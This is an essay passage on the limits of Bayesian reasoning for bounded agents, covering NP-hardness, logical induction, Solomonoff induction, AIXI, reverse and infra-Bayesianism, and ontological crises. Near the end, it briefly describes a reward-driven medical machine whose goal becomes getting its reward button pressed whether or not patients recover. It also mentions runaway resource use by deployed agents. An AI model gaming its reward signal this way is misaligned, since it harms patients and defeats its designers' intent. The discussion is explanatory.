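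A Bayesian network needs fewer numbers to store credences because it records only the direct influences between facts. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, 300 facts need at most 2,400 numbers. But calculating an answer the doctor wants, such as the probability of pneumonia given a fever and a clear X-ray, can still require adding up the probabilities of a vast number of combinations of facts.

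In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that this problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one is slow. "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly.

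The proof works by turning a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, a host has rules such as "at least one of Ann, Bob and Cath must come" and "at least one of Ann, Dev and Eve must stay away". Checking a guest list against the rules is easy, but finding a list that obeys hundreds of them can be very hard. In the network, a separate coin toss decides whether each guest comes, and a final variable is true if the list obeys every rule and false otherwise. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So anyone who could always calculate a network's probabilities quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

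Approximate probabilities may be good enough, but they can also be hard to compute. When there is no evidence to take into account, the doctor can easily approximate them by simulating the network a few thousand times and counting how often each outcome occurs. Evidence makes this harder, because most of the simulated patients won't match the real one and the doctor has to discard them. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even getting within a fixed margin of the right answer is NP-hard in general. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that approximation alone therefore can't make Bayesian models of the mind tractable, and that such models also need limits on the situations they cover.

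*Some issues with Bayesian epistemology*, a blog post, makes the same objection to Bayesian reasoning as an ideal. Updating takes little computation if an agent's only evidence is a single yes-or-no bit, but a general theory of reasoning has to cover more than that. Some of the calculations such a theory requires may be impossible for any computer, however long it runs.

### Being unsure of a theorem

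The person with twelve errands isn't missing any evidence about the town, so Bayes' rule gives them nothing to update on. The assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs comes directly from the probability axioms. Philosophers call it *logical omniscience*.

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that "1 + 1 = 2" then logically implies "the digit is a 7", as it implies every mathematical truth. Under the probability axioms, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can sensibly give 7 a credence of 10%, but doing so breaks the axioms.

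Earlier writers suggested enforcing the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. But the reasoner needs a credence before the proof, and this suggestion doesn't say what it should be. Garrabrant and colleagues' answer, *logical induction*, treats credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a credence of 10% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 10 cents. A slow process proves theorems one by one, and traders bet against the reasoner in the meantime. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trading strategy earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

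Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, for digits too far out to calculate in time. Each share pays $1 if the claim is true, which happens for about a tenth of the digits. A trader who sells one share each time makes about 20 cents a share on average, so the total profit grows without limit. The criterion forbids this, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

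Garrabrant and colleagues prove from the criterion that a logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical facts, often long before it could verify them one by one. For example, if a program only ever prints numbers in a certain range, the inductor comes to expect outputs in that range without running the program on every input. They also prove that it learns what its own credences are, avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference and trusts its future credences more than its present ones. In the limit, its credences obey the probability axioms.

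Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but they describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow because it has to simulate a growing number of traders and search for prices they can't exploit, and each round can take longer than the last. Its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and it doesn't choose what to reason about.

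Still, it answers the objection that nobody could have principled credences about unproved theorems. It also suggests a fairer standard than the Dutch book test in the last section. A bounded agent can't avoid every bet that is certain to lose it money, because spotting some of them takes unlimited mathematical reasoning, but it might reasonably aim to avoid the ones that an opponent with limited computing power could find.

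### Four ways to repair the model

The social scientist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people *satisfice*, meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might take the first offer above £300,000. This rule needs no probabilities for future offers and very little arithmetic. But it gives no reason to set the threshold at £300,000, and a seller who sets it at £3 million may never sell.

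Researchers still disagree about whether satisficers are making the best of limited resources or whether optimising is the wrong idea altogether. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give an example that fits the first view. An agent draws balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn, replacing each one and recording the highest number so far. The highest numbers are rare, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. Early draws help a lot but later ones help less and less, so the best policy is to stop after about 35 draws, when the agent can expect a highest number of roughly 9.3.

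In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality*, which applies expected utility to programs instead of actions. Take a machine M and an environment E, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on M in E. The bounded-optimal program has the highest V of all the programs M can run. A chess computer with three minutes for a game should run a different program from one with three hours, and neither program has to find the best move every time. Since a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, a best one always exists. Finding that program may be harder than the problem the program is meant to solve, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

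*Resource-rational analysis*, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths did much to develop, uses a similar idea to explain human thinking. Researchers assume that a mind has certain operations available and that each takes some time or effort. They work out which strategy best balances good decisions against the time and effort of making them, then compare it with what people do. If the two differ, they revise the assumptions and repeat the comparison. This is a reasonable way to do science as long as the estimates of time and effort rest partly on something other than the behaviour being explained. Otherwise, a researcher could make any habit look optimal by choosing estimates to suit it, much as Shah's utility function suits the twitching robot.

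Ortega and Braun put the cost into a formula. The agent starts with default probabilities p₀(x) of choosing each option x. Thinking changes these to new probabilities p(x), and the agent pays more the further it moves from the default. It chooses p to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) ÷ p₀(x))

The first part is expected utility and the second is the cost of thinking. The number β measures the agent's resources, so a higher β makes thinking cheaper. The solution is

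p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options with utilities 1 and 0, its default is to pick either with probability 0.5, and β = 1. It then picks the better option with probability 0.5e ÷ (0.5e + 0.5), or about 0.73. Under the formula, it is optimal for this agent to pick the worse option more than a quarter of the time.

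| Policy | Expected utility | Cost of thinking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the default | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pick the better option with probability 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always pick the better option | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

At β = 5 the probability rises to 0.993. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The standard model is therefore a special case in which the agent's computation is unconstrained.

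Ortega and Braun justify the formula with physics. Any agent that processes information has to change the state of something physical, such as the voltages on a chip, and pushing a system into a particular state takes work. But the penalty in the formula depends on how far the agent's choice probabilities move, not on how many steps it took to decide. The penalty for betting correctly on whether 87,653 is odd is the same as for betting correctly on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, if the agent starts at 50:50 both times. Ortega and Braun left the connection with running time and memory to future work, which is a large omission for an agent that has to do the calculations.

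### Deciding how long to think

If an agent has to account for the resources its thinking uses, it seems to need to work out whether more thinking is worthwhile. Working that out also uses resources, so the agent must first decide whether to do it, and so on without end. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* raises this regress against any attempt to include the resources used by computation in the decision problem. Ortega and Braun argue that maximising utility with limited resources is a more complicated problem than simply maximising it, which has the even odder consequence that an agent with fewer resources would have a harder problem to solve.

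They reply that a bounded agent must not reason about its own limits at all. It draws options at random until its time runs out and takes the best one it has found. An observer can then describe its choices with the formula. They prove that such an agent behaves very nearly as the formula predicts, with β corresponding to the number of draws.

A chess player with a clock does something similar. She might spend about a fortieth of her remaining time on each move, and a bit more if the position looks dangerous. Following this rule takes almost no thought. It's probably not the best possible rule, but she doesn't have to prove that it is before she moves. She may have learned it from a coach or from losing on time. In bounded optimality, a designer settles such rules in advance by choosing the program.

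I've found nothing to fault in that reply as far as it goes.

Because of the regress, an agent cannot calculate the ideal amount of thinking before every decision, but it can have good habits about when to stop thinking without that calculation. The drawback of this reply is that "optimal" becomes an outside observer's description of the agent, as a consistent price per life was for Robert the hospital administrator.

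An agent can have other abilities without being good at deciding when to stop. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource use among the recurring failures of deployed AI agents.

### A world bigger than the agent

The repairs so far limit how much an agent can calculate, but an agent is also limited in how much of the world it can represent. *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) observes that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every possible action. An agent inside its environment can't do this, because an exact model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that AIXI avoids this problem only because it is outside its environment and uncomputable.

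The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton turned this into what they call the *big world hypothesis*. According to a summary by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, Javed's version is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data. Sutton makes a stronger claim in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He thinks the world is obviously far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents, whose thoughts affect what happens. A bigger computer doesn't remove the difficulty if the other agents have bigger computers too. Sutton concludes that an agent has to use severe approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

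*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea precise by placing the agent inside a world that is itself a computer, such as Conway's Game of Life. This is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own and its eight neighbours'. An agent would be a pattern on a finite patch of the grid. The rest of the grid is always larger, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity always limits it. They also conclude that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but this depends on their score, which rewards behaviour that keeps getting more complex while staying predictable from the agent's experience. If a thermostat were scored only on holding a room at 20 degrees and already did so, learning more would not improve its score.

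The hypothesis seems right about politics or the stock market but wrong about noughts and crosses. Even in a large world, the best policy can be small, since nobody needs to model every atom in a lorry to step out of its way. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) contrasts this hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that deep neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Both could be true if that shared model is still rough.

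Where the hypothesis does hold, Doob's theorem is no longer very reassuring, because an agent much smaller than its world can usually consider only simplified models of that world. Its hypothesis space is therefore misspecified from the start.

### A proof about human-like AI

Van Rooij and a different group of colleagues, including Guest, drew a much bolder conclusion from computational hardness in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia has perfect data, with as many samples as needed of situations paired with what humans might do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The method only needs a reasonable chance of producing a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.

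The proof compares Ingenia's task with a puzzle about strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could give it the labelled strings, test the resulting program on new ones and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

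The argument is compatible with human thinking being a computation, and even an efficient one. The difficulty is finding the program. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step where the learning method receives the labelled strings. Ingenia's method has to learn human behaviour, and these strings are unrelated to it, so the method can fail on them without contradiction. The proof works only for a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, and computer scientists have long known that no fast method can do that.

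Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out kinds of learning that are known to be possible. Every step of the proof stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The proof would even rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

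Such tasks are learnable because they have structure. For example, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that some kinds of neural network are well suited to learning. A defender of the proof could answer that people can also follow procedures designed to be unpredictable, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No learner could predict the result without the key. But Guerzhoy doesn't consider this a natural or interesting task for a learner, and it might become easier if the data included the steps the person took.

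Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, though most forecasts of it don't depend on such a proof.

### Hard in the worst case

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type are. The host's guest list can be solved quickly, even with thousands of guests, if every rule names only two people, as in "Ann or Bob must come". Leaving Ann out then forces Bob in, which may force Cath out, and the host can follow the chain until it ends or reaches a contradiction. If a rule names three people, leaving Ann out still leaves a choice between Bob and Cath, and the choices multiply. Bayesian networks also vary in difficulty. If the links form a simple tree, exact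 updating takes time roughly proportional to the number of facts.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no machine can have a fast method that gives the right answer in every case of an NP-hard problem. This applies to a superintelligent machine as much as to a laptop, so neither can literally be a perfect Bayesian. A fast method could still be right in nearly all the cases that come up, or be often slightly wrong. Hardness results also set no limit on small problems, because they describe how the work grows as problems get larger.

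An NP-hardness proof guarantees only that some cases of a problem are hard. That isn't enough for cryptographers, who look for problems that are hard almost every time. Whether a reasoner meets the hard cases depends heavily on who picks them. Patients don't choose their symptoms to defeat a doctor's reasoning, and people can diagnose pneumonia even though brains face the same mathematical limits as computers.

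## Formal work on hypotheses the agent has not yet thought of

A doctor who could do every calculation instantly still couldn't diagnose a disease that nobody had described. Faster computation also wouldn't have helped the man with the dying houseplant think of the mop bucket.

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. He suggested that an undiscovered planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, was pulling on it. Suppose an astronomer gives the planet a credence of 0.6 and the belt 0.4 (all numbers here are made up). Observers then search the sky during an eclipse and see no planet. The probability of this result is 0.3 if the planet exists and 0.9 if the belt does, so Bayes' rule changes the credences to 1/3 for the planet and 2/3 for the belt. The right explanation was Einstein's general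 relativity, which wasn't on the list and so had a credence of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old credence by some number, so no observation could have raised it above zero.

An obvious fix is to reserve some credence for "something else", which philosophers call a *catch-all hypothesis*. Suppose it gets 0.1, leaving 0.54 for the planet and 0.36 for the belt. To update on the failed search, the astronomer now needs the probability of seeing no planet if the truth is something else. This probability is an average over all the theories nobody has thought of, weighted by how likely each one is, and the astronomer can't weigh theories they can't describe. Credence in "something else" could fall to 0 if the average is 0, or rise to about 0.17 if it is 1. In both cases the planet is half as likely as the belt, and several formal proposals build on the fact that such ratios don't depend on the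 catch-all.

### Making room for a new theory

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed how an agent might revise its probabilities when it discovers a new possibility. When evidence rules out some possibilities, Bayes' rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Karni and Vierø likewise preserve the ratios between the old possibilities when a new one is added. If the astronomer starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two older theories and then gives relativity 0.2, the older theories fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still a ratio of 3 to 2.

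Karni and Vierø derive this from preferences between bets, as Savage did with ordinary credences. With credences of 0.6 in the planet and 0.4 in the belt, the astronomer should be indifferent between winning £40 if the planet exists and £60 if the belt does (treating money as utility), since both bets are worth £24. Neither bet pays anything if relativity is true. One of Karni and Vierø's axioms requires that the choice between two bets stay the same when the agent learns of a new possibility on which both pay the same. After the discovery both bets are worth £19.20, so the astronomer is still indifferent.

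But the axioms don't determine the 0.2, since the astronomer could give relativity 0.01 or 0.9 and still satisfy them. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. That's fair, but deciding how seriously to take a new theory is much of what scientists do when they evaluate one.

Keeping the ratios can also look wrong. Suppose a detective suspects the butler (0.6) or the gardener (0.4), mainly because a witness saw someone who looked like the butler. The detective then learns that the butler has an identical twin. If the twin gets 0.2 and the ratio between the butler and the gardener stays the same, the butler drops to 0.48 and the gardener to 0.32. It seems more sensible to split the butler's 0.6 between the twins and leave the gardener at 0.4.

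A defender can say that the detective has refined an old possibility, "someone with the butler's face", instead of adding a new one. Karni and Vierø have a separate theorem for refinements, which keeps the gardener's probability at 0.4 here. But then somebody has to decide whether the discovery was a refinement or a new possibility before applying the rule.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks instead why an agent should trust its old probability ratios after learning that it had overlooked something important. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that two theories are equally likely and 10% confident that the first is twice as likely. It acts on whichever opinion it finds most probable. When a new possibility appears, the first opinion might split into ten versions with 9% each, while the second stays whole at 10%. The agent then switches to the second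 opinion, and its ratio jumps from 1:1 to 2:1. The result depends on the agent picking one opinion instead of averaging them, but people often work with a single best model.

### The inspector's test strips

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, call their approach *open-minded Bayesianism*. Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. The inspector assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen and 20% in a dirty one. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is clean and about 1 in 3,000 if it is dirty. If the inspector initially thought clean and dirty were equally likely, they should now, by Bayes' rule, be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is dirty.

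The inspector then wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive. This seems a much better explanation, and the five results seem to support it. Ordinary updating can't represent that support, because the inspector had already taken the results into account before thinking of contamination. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*. It also arises with general relativity, which explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years.

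Wenmackers and Romeijn let the inspector give the new hypothesis the prior it would have had at the start, then redo the calculation. With equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Until another hypothesis is added, the inspector updates in the normal way, assuming that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The catch-all keeps a share of the prior, but nobody has to specify how large. As a result, the inspector can compare the listed hypotheses but can't say how likely any of them is in absolute terms. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limit, which seems to reflect what the inspector knows.

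A second drawback is that an open-minded agent can find the true hypothesis and still never settle on its predictions, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent has the right theory of it. Every so often, someone proposes a new theory on which the next flip is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a credence of 15%. Each time, the agent's probability for tails rises above the correct 10%. A theory made up afterwards to fit all the past flips can have this effect even with a very small prior. After ten flips, a prior of 1 in 200 typically gives it a credence above 10%.

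Sterkenburg and de Heide restore the guarantee with two rules. All future hypotheses must share a limited reserve of prior credence, and the agent must treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent itself did. But the second rule removes the attraction of the open-minded approach, because the inspector's five positive tests would no longer favour the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated.

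None of these proposals explains how the inspector came to think of the strips. They start once somebody has suggested the new hypothesis.

### Listing every hypothesis in advance

The strongest formal reply is to put every hypothesis on the list at the start, so that none can be new. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed doing this for all the hypotheses a computer can represent. Any observations can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, and a hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for what comes next. For a hypothesis ν, let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. *Solomonoff's prior*, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines it, gives a string x the weight

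ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and ν(x) is the probability of x under ν. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight. One that takes 100 bits to write down gets about a million times the weight of one that takes 120.

If some computable hypothesis μ generates the data, this mixture's predictions converge on μ's with probability 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof of a related bound. Since μ is one term in the sum, ξ(x) is always at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). Suppose each prediction is scored by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so that lower is better. The mixture's total score can then exceed μ's by at most K(μ) bits, however long the data continue. If μ takes 1,000 bits to write down, the mixture's total is at most 1,000 bits worse than μ's, even after a billion observations.

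The computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI receives observations and numerical rewards from its environment. It follows the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × (expected total reward of π in environment ν)

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI has the highest average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, but isn't the best agent in every environment. AIXI also explores without a separate rule for doing so. It will press an unfamiliar button if what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up.

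If a houseplant were dying because a cleaner emptied a mop bucket of dirty water into its pot, AIXI could work out the cause without having to think up a new hypothesis. Some program on its list already describes the cleaner doing this, and the evidence would raise that program's weight.

### What a complete list costs

No computer can run AIXI, because some programs get stuck and never produce another prediction, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. An algorithm can approximate Solomonoff's predictions, but it can't compute how close the approximation is.

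The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more basic obstacle in 1963. For any computer program that predicts bits, we can build a sequence by always making the next bit whichever value the program gives the lower probability, or either value if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by running the predictor, but the predictor never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable pattern. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method", since a method that nobody can carry out hardly counts as one.

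Putnam's argument applies to any approximation of AIXI that a real machine could run. But the sequence it constructs to defeat a predictor, like the hardest cases of an NP-hard problem, may never come up unless an opponent chooses it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text could be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, and that the approximation should improve with scale. They consider the argument that current methods could reach superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive.

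Solomonoff's prior also depends on a choice of programming language, or *reference machine*, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so the lengths differ by no more than the interpreter's length. This is the usual defence of the prior, but with a 1,000-bit interpreter, two versions of the prior could still give a hypothesis weights that differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The difference matters less as data accumulate, but an agent may have to act before it has enough data.

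For AIXI, the choice of reference machine may always matter. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any policy can be optimal on some reference machine, a result summarised in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026). For example, one can choose a reference machine on which the shortest programs describe worlds where moving ends all reward forever. AIXI then sits still, and so never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. A pure predictor is safer in this respect because its predictions don't affect the data it receives.

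Averaging over all reference machines doesn't remove the need to choose one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* shows that the average belongs to the same class of priors. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead ties the prior to the information available from the predictor's position, and proves that a rival predictor can do better only to the extent that information about the data was built into it. This is a good defence of using the prior for prediction, but it doesn't obviously help an agent that fails to act because it expects acting to end badly.

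### An agent inside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. AIXI treats its policy as fixed, so it can't consider the possibility that something in the world will damage its computer and change how it chooses. Its list of possible worlds can't properly include such an event, because every world on the list is computable and AIXI isn't, which means none of them contains AIXI. If a real AIXI existed, its supposedly complete list would leave out the actual world. For the same reason, two AIXIs couldn't model each other accurately.

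The simplest repair is to use Solomonoff's prior to predict the agent's actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied this in a simple environment where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same number back. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability the prior assigns to a matching reply never settles near 1. The pattern is simple, but these action sequences are uncomputable, so the whole history lies outside the hypothesis space. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments, but whether it does so in random ones is an open question. It is also not known whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence.

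A more successful repair uses an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. It answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. If the agent and the worlds on its list can use the oracle, the list can include worlds that contain the agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses this device to build a theory of universal agents that are part of the world they model. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, which has to predict its own actions. The agent's predictions converge on the truth if the real universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*. The paper proves that its agents meet this condition even when they model one another.

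An embedded agent can behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory each should defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If it thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so it cooperates when q is above 5/7. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to universes full of similar agents, because one short program can describe them all.

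These results remove an inconsistency in the theory, but they don't make the agent possible to build. Wyeth and Hutter note that an algorithm can approximate the oracle version of AIXI, which no one has shown for the original, but the approximation still assumes unlimited computation.

### When the truth is not on the list

Real agents therefore have incomplete lists of hypotheses, and more data may not help them. If the food inspector never considers that the strips might be at fault, each further positive test multiplies the odds that the kitchen is dirty by 20. After ten positive tests the odds are about 10 trillion to one, even though the kitchen may be spotless and the inspector has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

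Bruinsma and colleagues point out that theorems about when credences settle on a sensible answer despite misspecification need much stronger conditions than those for a correct model. Seemingly harmless details of a prior can also cause large errors. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* describes a statistician who wants to know what share of cancer patients survive. The statistician's prior allows each patient's chance of survival to depend on their biology in almost any way, with similar patients having similar chances. Of 100 patients sampled, 80 survive, but the estimate for the whole population stays close to 50%, because under this prior the sample provides almost no information about patients who differ from those in it. A different prior solves this problem, but the essay argues that it returns with more complicated questions.

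Bruinsma and colleagues recommend treating a model as provisional, checking its predictions against the data and changing it if the predictions fit badly. This is good advice, and the inspector did roughly that. But a low probability isn't enough to make data count against a model. Every possible sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so by that standard any sequence would be evidence that the coin wasn't fair. To find a result suspicious, the inspector needs some idea of what else might produce it.

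*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes what counts as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent takes the action whose worst-case expected utility over the set is highest:

choose A to maximise the minimum of EU(A) over all distributions in the set

Suppose a farmer knows only that the chance of drought is between 10% and 50%. Wheat is worth 100 in a wet year and nothing in a drought, while millet is worth 60 either way. Wheat's expected utility could be as low as 50, so a farmer who compares the crops by their worst case plants millet. A Bayesian farmer who settled on a 30% chance of drought would plant wheat, for an expected utility of 70. Economists had studied this worst-case rule since the 1980s, and Kosoy and Appel developed it into a theory of learning.

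A hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which is useful for a small agent in a big world. In Wyeth and Hutter's easy environment, one such hypothesis is "the reply always matches the action, and the actions could be anything". The agent doesn't need a correct model of the whole history, because the true distribution only has to be somewhere in the set of distributions the hypothesis allows.

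But someone still has to choose the sets. If all of the inspector's sets assume that the strips work, the inspector will overlook contamination as before. A set broad enough to let the strips do anything would make the tests worthless. Similarly, a farmer who can't rule out drought will plant millet even where it has rained every summer for a century. Infra-Bayesianism gives useful protection, but only against the kinds of error the agent has allowed for.

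### When the outcomes change too

New discoveries can also change the outcomes that an agent cares about. Suppose followers of the ancient physician Galen, who thought health was a balance of four fluids called humours, designed a medical machine. Its utility function gives the highest value to patients whose humours are in balance. The machine then learns modern physiology and finds that one of the humours, black bile, doesn't exist. Its utility function now assigns numbers to states that the machine no longer thinks are possible. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in a 2011 paper.

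Karni and Vierø cover an easier case, in which new outcomes join the old ones. One of their examples is the arrival of syphilis in Europe, which gave sex a consequence that nobody had considered. They assume that learning about a new outcome doesn't change how an agent ranks gambles among the old ones, so the new utility function extends the old one. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent assign a utility to consequences it can't yet imagine, so their model can describe an explorer who fears the unknown. But their assumption about gambles applies only to outcomes on both the old list and the new one. If the medical machine's new list has no humours on it, the assumption doesn't constrain the machine's new preferences.

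De Blanc looked for a translation between the two models. The method matches each state in the new model with old states that respond similarly to the agent's actions, and derives the new state's utility from theirs. "Humours in balance" might correspond to "no fever and a good appetite", since rest and food tend to lead to both. This could work well when the old model was a less detailed version of the new one. But several translations may fit about equally well, and the one that best preserves the agent's predictions may not preserve what its designers cared about.

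AIXI avoids the problem because its utility comes from a reward signal, which stays the same however its picture of the world changes. If a nurse presses a button to reward the medical machine whenever a patient recovers, the machine never has to work out what "recovery" means. But its goal is then to have the button pressed, whether or not patients recover.

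## The argument that creative explanation is not Bayesian inference

Most of the proposals in the last section concern what an agent should do with a new hypothesis once somebody has thought of it. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, believes that the ability to think of new hypotheses is what makes a mind intelligent, and that AI researchers have mostly been working on something else. His argument comes largely from the twentieth-century philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science consists of bold guesses and attempts to refute them.

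### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch made the argument in "Creative blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, and again in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He doesn't number the steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. Knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at explanations, look for faults in their guesses and drop the ones that fail.
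2. Nobody derives theories from data. Data can count against a guess but can't supply it.
3. Assigning probabilities to explanations doesn't produce new ones.
4. A machine built to predict, or to maximise a reward, can only fit its ideas to data or to a goal that somebody else chose.
5. So such a machine is not a general intelligence, however well it performs.

Deutsch is sure that machines can think, and this argument doesn't deny it. His reason is that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. He suspects that only one idea is missing, because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, even though their DNA is very similar.

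To illustrate the third premise, Deutsch imagines an early human watching someone cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling. To copy this properly, the watcher has to guess what the groove is for. Bayes' rule could help choose between two guesses, but it can't supply either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as ruling out some possibilities and rescaling the credences of the rest. That never adds a possibility, so the third premise is true.

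In Walker's *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview, Deutsch illustrates the second premise with a nice example from Jules Verne. When Verne wrote *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, around 1870, nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne argued that there must be a continent, because the southern seas have more icebergs than the northern ones, and icebergs break off glaciers, which form on land. The idea of a continent isn't contained in a list of iceberg sightings, however long, so somebody had to think of it.

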